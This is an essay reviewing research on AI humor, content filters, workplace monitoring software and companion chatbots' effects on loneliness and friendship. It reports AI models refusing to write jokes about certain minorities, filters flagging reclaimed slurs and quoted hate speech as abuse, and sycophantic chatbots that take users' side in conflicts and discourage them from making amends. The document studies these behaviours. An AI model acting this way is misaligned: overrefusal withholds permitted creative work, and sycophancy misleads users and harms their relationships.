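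Different crowds also disagree about which jokes are better. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, trained a program to predict which of two jokes people would prefer. After training on Reddit votes, it was right 83 percent of the time on other Reddit jokes but only 51 percent of the time on jokes from a site where visitors compare AI-written one-liners. Programs trained on the other two datasets were right 61 to 72 percent of the time on unfamiliar crowds, so some taste is shared. Still, a reward model trained on one crowd's preferences may predict another's little better than chance.

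Raters have a further habit that could hurt jokes, a preference for familiar wording. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. People tended to rate an answer as more helpful if a language model without preference training gave its wording a higher probability. If α is the strength of this bias, training on such ratings has the following effect on equally good answers:

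new probability ∝ original probability^(1 + α/β)

With invented values of α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 3. If two jokes are equally funny but the original model produces one three times as often as the other, the trained model produces it 27 times as often. The ratings covered general helpfulness, though, and the bias may be weaker for jokes, since a joke has to surprise people.

### The same few jokes

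A chatbot that tells a million people the same good joke earns the full reward each time. *The Steering Budget* (2026) explains that variety is a property of a collection, so a reward can encourage it by scoring whole sets of outputs but can't by scoring one output at a time. Repetition is a particular problem for humor because a joke that depends on a violated expectation loses most of its force the second time someone hears it.

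In 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting found that more than 90 percent of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT repeated the same 25, as Tikhonov and Ivanov recount. Newer models also repeat themselves, but with different material. The models in *Persona Generators* (2026) kept returning to skeletons, atoms and a snail that walks into a car dealership when given ordinary prompts for comedy writing.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of such repetition. The researchers gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, with settings that encourage variety, and scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning the same content. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82, so switching chatbots might not give users much new material.

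Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will always resemble each other somewhat. Even pairs that expressed different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity 20 to 32 percent of the time. Jiang and colleagues also didn't compare the models with people, so nobody knows how alike 50 people's answers would have been. But Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that models repeat certain answers. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river.

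Preference training seems to be part of the cause of this sameness. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that traced the loss of variety to this stage and found that the earlier stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, preserved variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that sameness isn't inevitable, since some models' outputs are more varied than the human text they should match.

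Much of the variety also survives training. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two thirds of it by changing the request, for example from a joke about coffee to five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. Across poems, stories and jokes, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Slocum and colleagues changed the training by adding a separate control for variety. At one setting, a 60–40 split in people's taste would stay 60–40 in the model's output, but quality fell when they pushed variety too far, so the method worked best at a compromise.

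### What filters mistake for abuse

A content filter is usually a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. Companies apply filters to social media posts, training data, and chatbot prompts and responses. A filter given only a single message lacks most of the context that makes teasing harmless, such as who is speaking and how long the two people have known each other.

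*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) measured how often language models wrongly label text as hate speech. GLM, a Chinese model, did so for 10.4 percent of harmless statements about Black people and for at most 3.6 percent of those about other groups. Eight of its 13 errors were reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group now use themselves. The test included reclaimed slurs for only some groups, which explains much of the gap between groups. Such errors could still affect people who use those words to joke with their friends.

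MiniMax, another Chinese model, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements (16 percent) that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. In its written explanations, it identified the words as quotations but still treated them as objectionable. Satire also repeats ugly views in order to mock them, so it may be wrongly flagged too. This is an inference, because nobody appears to have published a comparable error rate for satire or for teasing between friends.

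The mistakes arise because classifiers learn slurs mainly from examples by people outside the group, who tend to use them as insults (*Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, 2026). The labeling instructions in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) separate slurs that people use with public pride from those they use only among themselves, as a sign of camaraderie. The second kind would be an insult coming from an outsider, so analyzing the word alone can't show whether it is one. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, also lists false alarms over dialect and over swearing for exaggeration, both common in friendly talk.

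*xList-Hate* (2026) proposes that a filter use a checklist that includes whether the speaker endorses the hateful words or is quoting or satirizing them. MiniMax's explanations suggest that this check won't be enough, since a model can recognize a quotation and still flag it. Simply loosening filters has a drawback too, because *Same Sentence, Different Construct* also found that models missed real hate speech more often for some groups than for others, even when the wording was the same.

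A filter can also be a line in a prompt. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a joke-writing system whose instructions include "Non-offensive; avoid targeting people/groups." Most comedians would consider this reasonable advice for a stranger's wedding but useless for a roast, where the jokes are meant to target someone.

### How funny the models are now

The best-known evidence that models write dull jokes is now out of date. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) studied 20 professional comedians who wrote material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard for about 45 minutes in 2023. One compared the results to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Their answers gave the tools an average score of 54.6 out of 100 for creative support, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. All 20 already used AI in their work, so other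 comedians might have been harsher.

They blamed safety filters and instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Some said the tools refused to write about certain minorities, including their own, which erased the people the filters were supposed to protect. The study had no unfiltered model for comparison, so it couldn't show whether filters made the jokes bland or the models of 2023 just weren't very funny.

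In two studies, audiences responded to AI jokes at least as well as to human ones. *Think you're funny?* (Gersema, 2024) reports an experiment that compared ChatGPT's jokes with those of members of the public. Nearly 70 percent of participants found ChatGPT's funnier and about 25 percent preferred the human ones, according to Axios' *AI asks* (2025). *Can AI Make Us Laugh?* (Toplyn and Amir, 2025) set a harder test by measuring audience laughter, and found that jokes from Witscript, a specialized AI joke writer, got as much laughter as a professional's.

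By 2026 a general-purpose model could compete with more elaborate joke-writing systems. In *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) ran a competition in which 37 teams' systems wrote jokes and people voted between them. To rule out memorized jokes, the organizers required unusual word pairs or references to recent headlines. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with simple prompts, tied for first place in every category. Tikhonov and Ivanov's much more elaborate system, which wrote 50 candidates for each prompt and then picked one, ranked first in English and Chinese, but most such systems were barely ahead of plain Gemini, within the margin of error. Tikhonov and Ivanov concluded that picking the funniest joke is harder than writing it.

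How well a model picks jokes depends on whose taste it has to match. The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* (2026) reports on a model that researchers trained on the reasoning of professional caption writers. In 76.1 percent of cases, the model correctly predicted which of two cartoon captions readers in general preferred, compared with 65.6 percent for people without expertise.

Individual taste is much harder to predict. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models on records of the party game Cards Against Humanity, in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. The models chose the same card as the player 13 to 18 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. Always choosing the most popular card would score only 19 percent, so perhaps nobody could do much better without knowing the player.

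The models agreed with each other more often, on 21 to 45 percent of rounds. Four of the five chose cards about bodies and sex more often than people did, but all five chose fewer cards about politics and society (6 to 8 percent, compared with 14 for people) and about identity (3 to 5 percent, compared with 10). Safety training may have steered the models away from those subjects, though the study didn't test the cause.

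Companies that use language models as raters could pass such tastes on to the next model. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) found that no model judged humor reliably by default, and that some favored jokes from their own model family. Their judgments became more consistent when the researchers had them analyze how each joke worked before choosing.

Strangers enjoy current models' jokes about as much as jokes written by other people, so it is wrong to call them dull. The better-supported complaint is that the jokes are too much alike. Most of these tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may write funnier and more varied jokes.

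### Do people joke less, and would wellbeing targets be to blame?

No study seems to have measured whether people who use chatbots joke less with each other. The closest evidence is an experiment described in Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows*. OpenAI's GPT-4o made memes that were funnier on average than those by people working alone or with a chatbot's help, although people made the funniest ones. Someone who saw those averages might leave the memes to the software, or might still enjoy making their own, even if they were less funny.

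People might also joke as often as before but make more similar jokes. Doshi and Hauser found that AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. The same might happen to written jokes. A man who has a chatbot write his wedding speech may get bigger laughs than he would with his own jokes, even if some guests have heard the chatbot's jokes at other weddings. But most everyday joking is a quick response to something that just happened, and a chatbot on a phone is too slow to replace it.

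There is also no direct evidence that wellbeing targets are the cause. None of these studies trained a model to improve a mood rating or a loneliness score. The ratings used in preference training mostly measure whether an answer is helpful, correct and safe, and the comedians complained about filters and instruction tuning.

The averaging argument would apply to a wellbeing target, though, because the formula holds for any reward. If a company rewarded a chatbot for users' average mood after each conversation, a joke that delighted 40 percent of them and annoyed the rest could lose to one that mildly pleased everybody. But the same reward might also encourage jokes, since laughing cheers people up. The larger effect would depend on how the company measured mood and whether the chatbot adapted to each user. A company could find out by training two copies of a model, one with the mood reward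 and one without, and comparing their jokes. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

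## How software management affects play and talk at work

Everyday joking requires other people within earshot and a moment to spare. Many adults spend most of their day around coworkers, and employers increasingly use software to decide how much spare time those coworkers have and to record how they use it.

### Banana time

The sociologist Donald Roy spent two months punching shapes out of plastic sheets alongside three other men, about twelve hours a day, six days a week. In "Banana Time" (1959), which also appeared as *Time and job satisfaction* (Roy, 1990), he called the tedium a "beast of monotony". The men broke it up with rituals. Every morning Ike stole the banana from Sammy's lunch box, shouted "Banana time!" and ate it while Sammy protested, yet Sammy kept bringing one. Peach time, window time and other small interruptions divided up the rest of the day.

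Then a joke that Roy had helped to set up offended George, the senior man, who stopped talking to the others except about work. The games ended and the hours dragged again until the men made up. Roy thought that, at most, the fun might have kept people from quitting. He didn't claim that it raised output.

The men could play their games because they controlled a few minutes of their own time and worked in a separate room that bosses seldom visited. Software can take away both the free minutes and the privacy.

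### What the software counts

A call center's phone system logs how long each call lasts and how long an agent waits before taking the next one. Scheduling software uses the averages to forecast how many agents a shift needs and to set their breaks. The same log counts toward each agent's rating, and a supervisor may get an alert when an agent stays unavailable for too long. Some products add a sentiment score, an estimate of how friendly or upset a speaker sounds. Many employers also send short wellbeing surveys and compare the results across teams.

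Warehouses collect similar data with handheld scanners. In a 2023 decision on Amazon's French warehouses, the country's data protection authority, the CNIL, described one indicator that flagged scanners left unused for ten minutes or more and another that recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes. The second indicator would probably have recorded banana time as an interruption.

Many firms use software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 firms about these tools for a 2025 report. In the United States, 90 percent of firms used at least one, compared with an average of 79 percent in four European countries and 40 percent in Japan.

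In the earlier example of the health coach, using up slack cost the user nothing she valued. At work, though, slack may be where the play happens, and shared slack disappears especially fast because two people can talk only when both are free. If their free moments fall at random, the time they share is:

shared free minutes per hour = 60 × (fraction of time each is free)²

If nine agents handle 100 calls an hour, each lasting 4.5 minutes, the calls take up 450 of their 540 minutes. Each agent then has 10 free minutes an hour, and two neighbors are free together for about 1.7 minutes. If the company cuts one agent, the other eight have 3.75 free minutes each, and two neighbors are free together for only 14 seconds. The cut reduces each remaining agent's free time by 62.5 percent and the time two neighbors have to talk by 86 percent.

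These numbers are invented, and real call centers have quiet spells that free everyone at once. Customers would also wait longer with eight agents, so the company has some reason to keep the ninth agent. But neither call times nor waiting times would measure the lost conversations.

### A curtain around the production line

*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) reports an experiment on privacy at work in a mobile phone factory in southern China, where managers could see across floors as long as football fields. Three Chinese-born students first worked on the lines for a month without revealing that they were researchers. Their coworkers taught them a "ton of little tricks" for working faster, and taught them to follow the official instructions instead whenever a manager came near.

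The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so the tricks brought them no extra money. They hid the tricks because doing things differently could get them in trouble and explaining a better method to managers took too much effort. Part of a line supporter's job was to keep a lookout. Workers liked the colored hats that marked people's rank, because the hats let them spot a manager from far away.

Bernstein had planned to make some lines even more visible, but changed his mind after a worker told one of the undercover students that it would be nice to have curtains all around the line. He picked two of about 16 lines at random and curtained them off for five months. Output on those lines rose from 216 to 240 working devices an hour, while output on the others went from 219 to 218. Depending on the statistical model, the estimated gain from the curtains was about 7 to 12 percent. Two lines is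 a small sample, and something else about them could have contributed. Attention from researchers probably doesn't explain the gain, because output also rose on the night shift, whose workers thought the curtains were there for the day shift.

Behind the curtain, people swapped jobs to learn each other's tasks, tried new methods and told the students that the line felt more like a team. The curtained lines quickly became the loudest, with the most talking. One senior leader from another line disliked talk during production, and the curtain made it harder for her to interfere. Bernstein relied on the undercover students' impressions for these findings, since nobody counted conversations or jokes. The evidence that privacy raised output is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it led to more play.

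The curtain hid how people worked, but managers could still see the results. Engineers tracked each line's output electronically, and the workers asked for a large monitor inside the curtain to show their progress toward the day's target. A company that uses software could likewise count finished devices without logging every pause.

Constant recording is harder to escape than a manager on his rounds. The factory workers could change their behavior when they saw a manager coming, then change it back. Someone who knows that software records every conversation has to consider whether a joke will seem harmless to a stranger who reads the transcript next month. Content filters already flag friendly insults as abuse, so a cautious person might wait to tell the joke until they're in the parking lot. This is a plausible guess, but Bernstein's experiment didn't test it.

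### What the averages say about monitoring and humor

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. It covers 70 samples of people with and without electronic monitoring. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0.10 is small and accounts for about 1 percent of the differences between people.

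| Outcome | All studies | With performance targets | Without targets | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Counterproductive behavior | 0.09 | Too few studies | Too few studies | Too few studies | Too few studies |

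On average, monitored people were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, and they performed no better. The link with stress appeared in real workplaces (0.16) but not in laboratories (0.00), perhaps because laboratory tasks don't put people's jobs at risk. Monitoring combined with performance feedback was associated with the most stress and the least satisfaction. This should concern designers of algorithmic management, since many such systems give constant feedback. However, half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, so they mostly describe simpler software.

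How employers monitor workers seems to matter. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that workers responded better when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively.

The four outcomes in the table don't include talk or humor. The closest is counterproductive behavior, which Siegel and colleagues define as voluntarily breaking an organization's norms, for example by working less than one could or humiliating a coworker. A strict supervisor could have classed banana time as counterproductive on both grounds.

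Research on humor at work has developed separately. *A meta-analysis of positive humor in the workplace* (Mesmer-Magnus, Glew and Viswesvaran, 2012) combined 49 samples totaling 8,532 people. Employees who used more positive humor performed and coped better, belonged to closer teams and reported less burnout. QIC-WD's *Humor* (2020), a summary for child welfare agencies, describes most of these associations as moderate, which would make them stronger than the average effects of monitoring. It also notes that the studies don't establish whether humor causes any of these outcomes. People may joke more when work is going well.

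Filming people gives somewhat better evidence, because it shows the order of events. *How fun are your meetings?* recorded 54 ordinary team meetings and coded every joke and laugh. Runs of humor, such as a joke, a laugh and then another joke, tended to prompt friendly remarks and new solutions to the problem.

Humor can also have drawbacks for an employer. Hayes (2021) combined studies of leaders and found that positive humor from a boss went with more helpful behavior among employees but also with more counterproductive behavior. An employer could track humor easily, since research in the Journal of Management Studies found that elaborate scales of "humor styles" added little to simply asking how often a boss uses humor.

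Apparently nobody has joined the two lines of research by measuring how much people joke before and after monitoring begins. A company about to install such software could do this with a few survey questions.

### Breaks at the same time

Optimization sometimes makes room for social time, as it did in a call center of a large North American bank. Before that, each employee had one 15-minute break a day besides lunch, and the schedule gave teammates breaks at different times so that a team always had enough people on the phones. Friends on the same team therefore had little chance to talk.

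*Understanding the Link Between Changes in Social Support and Changes in Outcomes* (Waber, 2011) studied four call center teams of about 20 people. For six weeks they wore badges that recorded who faced whom and how they spoke, but not their words. Waber compared these records with the average length of each person's calls, the center's main measure of efficiency. He also calculated how cohesive each person's network was, which depends largely on whether the people they talk to also talk to each other.

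People in more cohesive networks tended to have shorter calls (a correlation of −0.61), but total time spent talking face to face had almost no relation to call length (−0.06).

The researchers then had two of the four teams take their breaks together, waited three months and handed out the badges again. Cohesion had risen by a statistically significant 0.19, from an average of about 1.07 in the first round. Waber reports the change over time but gives no separate figure for the two teams that kept the old schedule, so some of the increase might have happened without the shared breaks.

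The bank hadn't yet released the second round of performance data when Waber finished his thesis. His supervisor, Pentland, reported a year later in *The New Science of Building Great Teams* (2012) that average call time fell by 8 percent overall and more than 20 percent in the weaker teams, and that employee satisfaction rose, sometimes by more than 10 percent. The manager decided to change the breaks at all ten of the bank's call centers, which employed 25,000 people, and forecast a gain of $15 million a year.

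The first-round data suggest a smaller effect. In Waber's regression, calls were 52 seconds shorter for each extra unit of cohesion, so a rise of 0.19 would predict a drop of about 10 seconds, or 4 percent of the average call. The rest of the 8 percent could come from better morale, or from something unrelated to the breaks. Weak teams also tend to improve after a bad spell without any intervention, which may have inflated the 20 percent figure.

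Later accounts give different numbers. *A U.S. Bank Improves Call Center Productivity and Employee Retention*, published by Humanyze, which sells the badge technology, reports a 23 percent rise in productivity and a 28 percent rise in retention. Discover magazine reports a productivity gain of 15 to 20 percent and a fall in turnover from about 40 percent to 12 percent. Pentland chaired the badge company, so he too had a commercial interest in a good result. Some outside support comes from a Japanese study described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Did you know peer interaction improves productivity at work*, in which an underperforming call center team became 13 percent more productive after its members began taking breaks together.

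Although the size of the gain is uncertain, the bank did change its schedule. It had staggered breaks to keep its phones covered, but it let teammates take them together after the badge data linked close groups to shorter calls. Its executives already suspected that separate breaks harmed employees' mental wellbeing, but the forecast savings gave the bank a reason to change the schedule even if it didn't value friendship for its own sake. Discover describes operators "cracking jokes like old friends" after the change, but the badges couldn't have detected the joking.

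This kind of protection lasts only as long as talk improves performance. Pentland reports that good teams have up to dozens of exchanges per working hour, and that performance falls beyond an ideal number. A manager who took this literally would encourage conversation up to that number and discourage it beyond that. Shared breaks were also easy to arrange at this bank because other teams could take the calls, whereas a small clinic with two receptionists couldn't send both to lunch at the same time.

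How the bank made the change probably mattered too. It gave people a shared 15 minutes and let them decide how to use it. At a software company that Pentland's group studied, longer lunch tables that seated strangers together had a huge effect on communication, while organized "beer meets" had little or none.

### When a chatbot answers instead of a colleague

AI tools could reduce contact between coworkers even if no software manages their work. Someone who walks over to ask a colleague about a spreadsheet may stay to hear about his weekend, but she has less reason to walk over if a chatbot can answer her question.

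Experiments so far show little sign of a large drop in contact, though they measure only part of it. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms and gave a random selection of them access to an AI assistant built into their office software. Workers who used the tool spent about two hours less on email each week but showed no clear change in meeting time. The data came from software logs, which wouldn't record a chat by the coffee machine.

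In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025), 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, and people using AI also reported more positive feelings about the task. A company that looked only at idea quality and labor costs might stop pairing people up. The experiment lasted a day, so it couldn't show how working alone for a year would affect friendships.

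Surveys and interviews can reveal losses that logs miss, but they can't establish the cause. When Anthropic questioned its own engineers in 2025, some said they now asked its chatbot Claude things they used to ask colleagues, and one was sad about needing other people less. These engineers use Claude unusually heavily and work for the company that makes it.

AI tools may also reduce the slack in a workday. In a February 2026 Harvard Business Review article, Ranganathan and Ye described following a technology company of about 200 people for eight months. Employees with AI tools worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and did small pieces of work during former breaks, such as lunch, though nobody had ordered them to. The study had no comparison group, but the pattern suggests that workers may fill their own spare minutes when they can start a task with a single sentence.

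### Workplace wellbeing programs

An employer worried about stress might offer a wellbeing program instead of changing the schedule. These programs usually include health screening, advice and fitness classes, and sometimes an app.

Large randomized trials of such programs have been disappointing. In the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) offered a program to a random subset of almost 5,000 university employees. After a year, it had increased health screening but had no significant effect on medical spending, productivity or most health behaviors. Participants were healthier than people who didn't take part, but they had been healthier before the program began, so a company that compared the two groups would have wrongly concluded that the program worked.

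Song and Baicker (2019) studied almost 33,000 employees of a warehouse retail chain and introduced a wellness program at 20 randomly chosen worksites. After 18 months, about 70 percent of employees at those sites said they exercised regularly, compared with 62 percent elsewhere. The study found no significant differences in blood pressure and other clinical measures, health spending, absence or job performance. The program would have looked successful if it had been judged only by survey answers about exercise.

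Fleming (2024) compared survey answers from 46,336 British workers and found that those who had used mental health programs such as resilience training, mindfulness classes or wellbeing apps were no better off than those who hadn't. Unhappier people may be more likely to sign up, which could hide a benefit.

These studies were mainly about health, so they can't show whether the programs changed how much people joked or talked at work. Most of the programs treat wellbeing as something each employee improves alone, whereas the bank's shared break changed when people could see each other. In *Fun at work, job engagement, and burnout*, Tzioti, Montgomery and Spiliou (2025) similarly distinguish fun that an organization arranges from fun that employees start themselves. Their meta-analysis found that people who had more fun at work were considerably more engaged in their jobs, but the link between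 fun and emotional exhaustion was weaker.

### What European law covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call center may not use voice analysis to track whether its agents sound angry, but it may analyze its customers' voices.

The guidelines limit the ban to biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The ban therefore doesn't cover ordinary wellbeing questionnaires, logs of task times and idle time, or software that scores the text of an agent's messages for friendliness. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it allocates tasks or evaluates workers, which brings duties such as human oversight but doesn't forbid the practice.

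The Platform Work Directive goes further, but only for people whose work is organized through a company's app or website, such as ride-hailing drivers and food delivery couriers. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. The companies' automated systems may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or about private conversations, and may not collect data while the person isn't working or offering to work. The directive also bars companies from using these systems to put undue pressure on the workers they employ.

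The directive requires platforms to give workers a way to contact each other privately and bars platforms from monitoring what they write. Couriers seldom share a lunchroom, so this channel may be their closest substitute. The directive doesn't guarantee them time to use it, and it doesn't cover employees in an ordinary warehouse or call center, even if similar software manages them.

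## Whether companion chatbots relieve loneliness at the cost of close relationships

Companion chatbots, such as Replika, offer users a friend or romantic partner to confide in. Many users feel less lonely, at least for a while, but researchers know much less about what happens to their friendships. Someone who tells a chatbot about her divorce, for example, may miss a conversation that would have brought her closer to a friend.

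### What a loneliness score leaves out

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, define loneliness as an unpleasant state in which people have less social connection than they want. Roughly:

loneliness = connection wanted − connection felt

The researchers measured loneliness with a three-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which covers feelings such as being left out but not whom a person talks to. Someone's score can fall because she has made a friend, because a chatbot makes her feel connected, or because she has come to want less from people.

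Reis and Shaver argue that intimacy grows when people confide in someone and feel understood. A chatbot can produce that feeling. In one experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people rated a companion chatbot 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, compared with 25 for an unemotional assistant built on the same model.

A friend can refuse, need something or leave. If she drives you to the hospital, the trip means more because she could have said no, and when she is in trouble, you can matter to her. A chatbot that is always available offers neither, and a loneliness scale wouldn't measure the difference. The dispute over Nozick's experience machine is also about whether such a difference matters to someone who feels equally good either way. But your friend may be lonelier without your phone calls, and your score doesn't include her loneliness.

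None of this makes loneliness a trivial thing to measure. It hurts, and chronic loneliness goes with depression, anxiety and poor physical health.

### How relief could reduce contact or increase it

Loneliness leads people to look for company. If a chatbot relieves a man's loneliness, he may not call his brother that evening. This is substitution, because the chatbot meets the felt need and he seeks less contact with other people.

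Relief from loneliness could also help people build close relationships. A shy student might rehearse an awkward conversation with a chatbot, find that it goes well, and be less afraid of having it with her roommate.

Both accounts predict that loneliness falls, at least at first, so a trial can't distinguish between them by measuring loneliness alone. It also has to record how much time participants spend with other people.

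### Trials that gave people a chatbot

In a 2023 experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale among people who talked to the chatbot or a stranger, changed little among those who watched YouTube, and rose by 5 points among those who did nothing. These four groups were small, with 37 to 58 people each.

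In a longer, seven-day experiment, the 314 people who completed daily 15-minute chats averaged 36.6 for loneliness before a chat and 30.7 afterwards. Another 362 people, who only filled in the questionnaire each day, scored 37.1 on day two, 35.0 on day three and 33.1 on day five. The chatbot users seem to have begun each session about as lonely as people who had no chatbot, which suggests that most of the relief wore off within a day. The researchers didn't record how much time participants spent with other people.

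Daily contact with a person may have a more lasting effect. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial of 296 first-semester university students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some chatted with a supportive AI friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The comparison somewhat favored the humans, because the paired students had first met briefly in person, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out.

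OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial with 981 people, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly varied whether they used text or one of two voices, and whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Neither the format nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness or on social interaction with real people. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and socialized less with real people, but lonelier people may have used it more. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial couldn't compare using one with going without.

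The same trial did find a change in whom people said they would confide in. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from before and after the four weeks. Among participants assigned to personal topics, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 32 to 43 percent, while the share who would choose a person fell from 83 to 72 percent. Participants could choose both. Answers barely changed among those assigned to impersonal topics. These are stated preferences, so participants may still have confided in their friends as often as before.

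Making a chatbot warmer doesn't seem to relieve loneliness. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues gave 2,028 British adults versions of an AI that ranged from cold and formal to eager for a relationship (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). After four weeks of weekday conversations, the warmer versions had no discernible effect on a combined score for loneliness and social connectedness, but they left people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100. Across all versions, 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. A company that tracked only how often users came back could mistake that wanting for satisfaction.

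*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot to word games over three weeks. The study found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but with 183 participants it could have missed a modest one.

The longest of these randomized trials tested an app that encourages users to connect with other people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assigned 486 students either to use Flourish for six weeks or to join a waiting list. The app's chatbot suggests things like paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. Loneliness fell in both groups as the semester went on, but slightly faster among students with the app, who also felt a stronger sense of belonging. Because the comparison group was on a waiting list, the benefit may have come partly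 from receiving any kind of attention. Three of the six researchers have ties to the company that makes the app.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking the sites. Over the two weeks, the two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw people in person more often (by 0.18) and felt more supported (by 0.10), while their working time didn't change significantly. They were still less lonely when surveyed two weeks later.

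This is the best evidence so far for substitution, and it comes mostly from people who weren't looking for company. About 84 percent used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Some said afterwards that they had asked family, friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. Others said they had more free time or fewer distractions, so less screen time may explain part of the effect.

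The effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26 percent) than out of the two-week group (14 percent), which could have distorted the comparison, though the researchers got similar results after adjusting for it. The trial also doesn't show what would happen if someone gave up a companion she talked to every night. She might call a friend or just be lonelier.

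The table shows what the trials that looked beyond loneliness recorded about other people.

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Recorded about other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | Effects on relationships |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other ways of using the chatbot | Social interaction |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the AI | Social connectedness, combined with loneliness |
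| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | Waiting list | Belonging and closeness to the university, not time |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | One day without AI | Number of people seen, time with them, support and satisfaction |

None of them asked the participants' friends or partners anything.

### A year of companion use

A friendship can fade over a year without anyone noticing a change in a given month, so short trials may miss the damage. The year-long studies are surveys, which can't separate cause from effect as well as trials can.

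Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, users who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The links were weak, with standardized coefficients of roughly 0.15. The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots reduced that time or whether people who already spent little time with others turned to chatbots.

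Psychologists Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Lonelier people later used chatbots more, and heavier users later became lonelier. PsyPost reports that on a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but more use didn't predict feeling more disconnected. If chatbots were steadily replacing friends, the broader measure should have shown it too, unless the effect was too small or too slow to detect.

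### Chatbots that take your side

A chatbot could also affect a friendship through the advice it gives. After a quarrel, a good friend might point out that you were rude, but many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they agree with users too readily.

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had people consult either a sycophantic AI or a less agreeable one about a conflict with another person. The sycophantic AI reduced people's willingness to repair the conflict by 28 percent in a study with hypothetical chats and by 10 percent in one with live conversations. Its answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. These figures measure intentions, so some people may have apologized anyway.

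Even so, participants rated the sycophantic AI's answers as better and were more inclined to use it again. Preference training could therefore teach a model to flatter users in ways that harm their relationships, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

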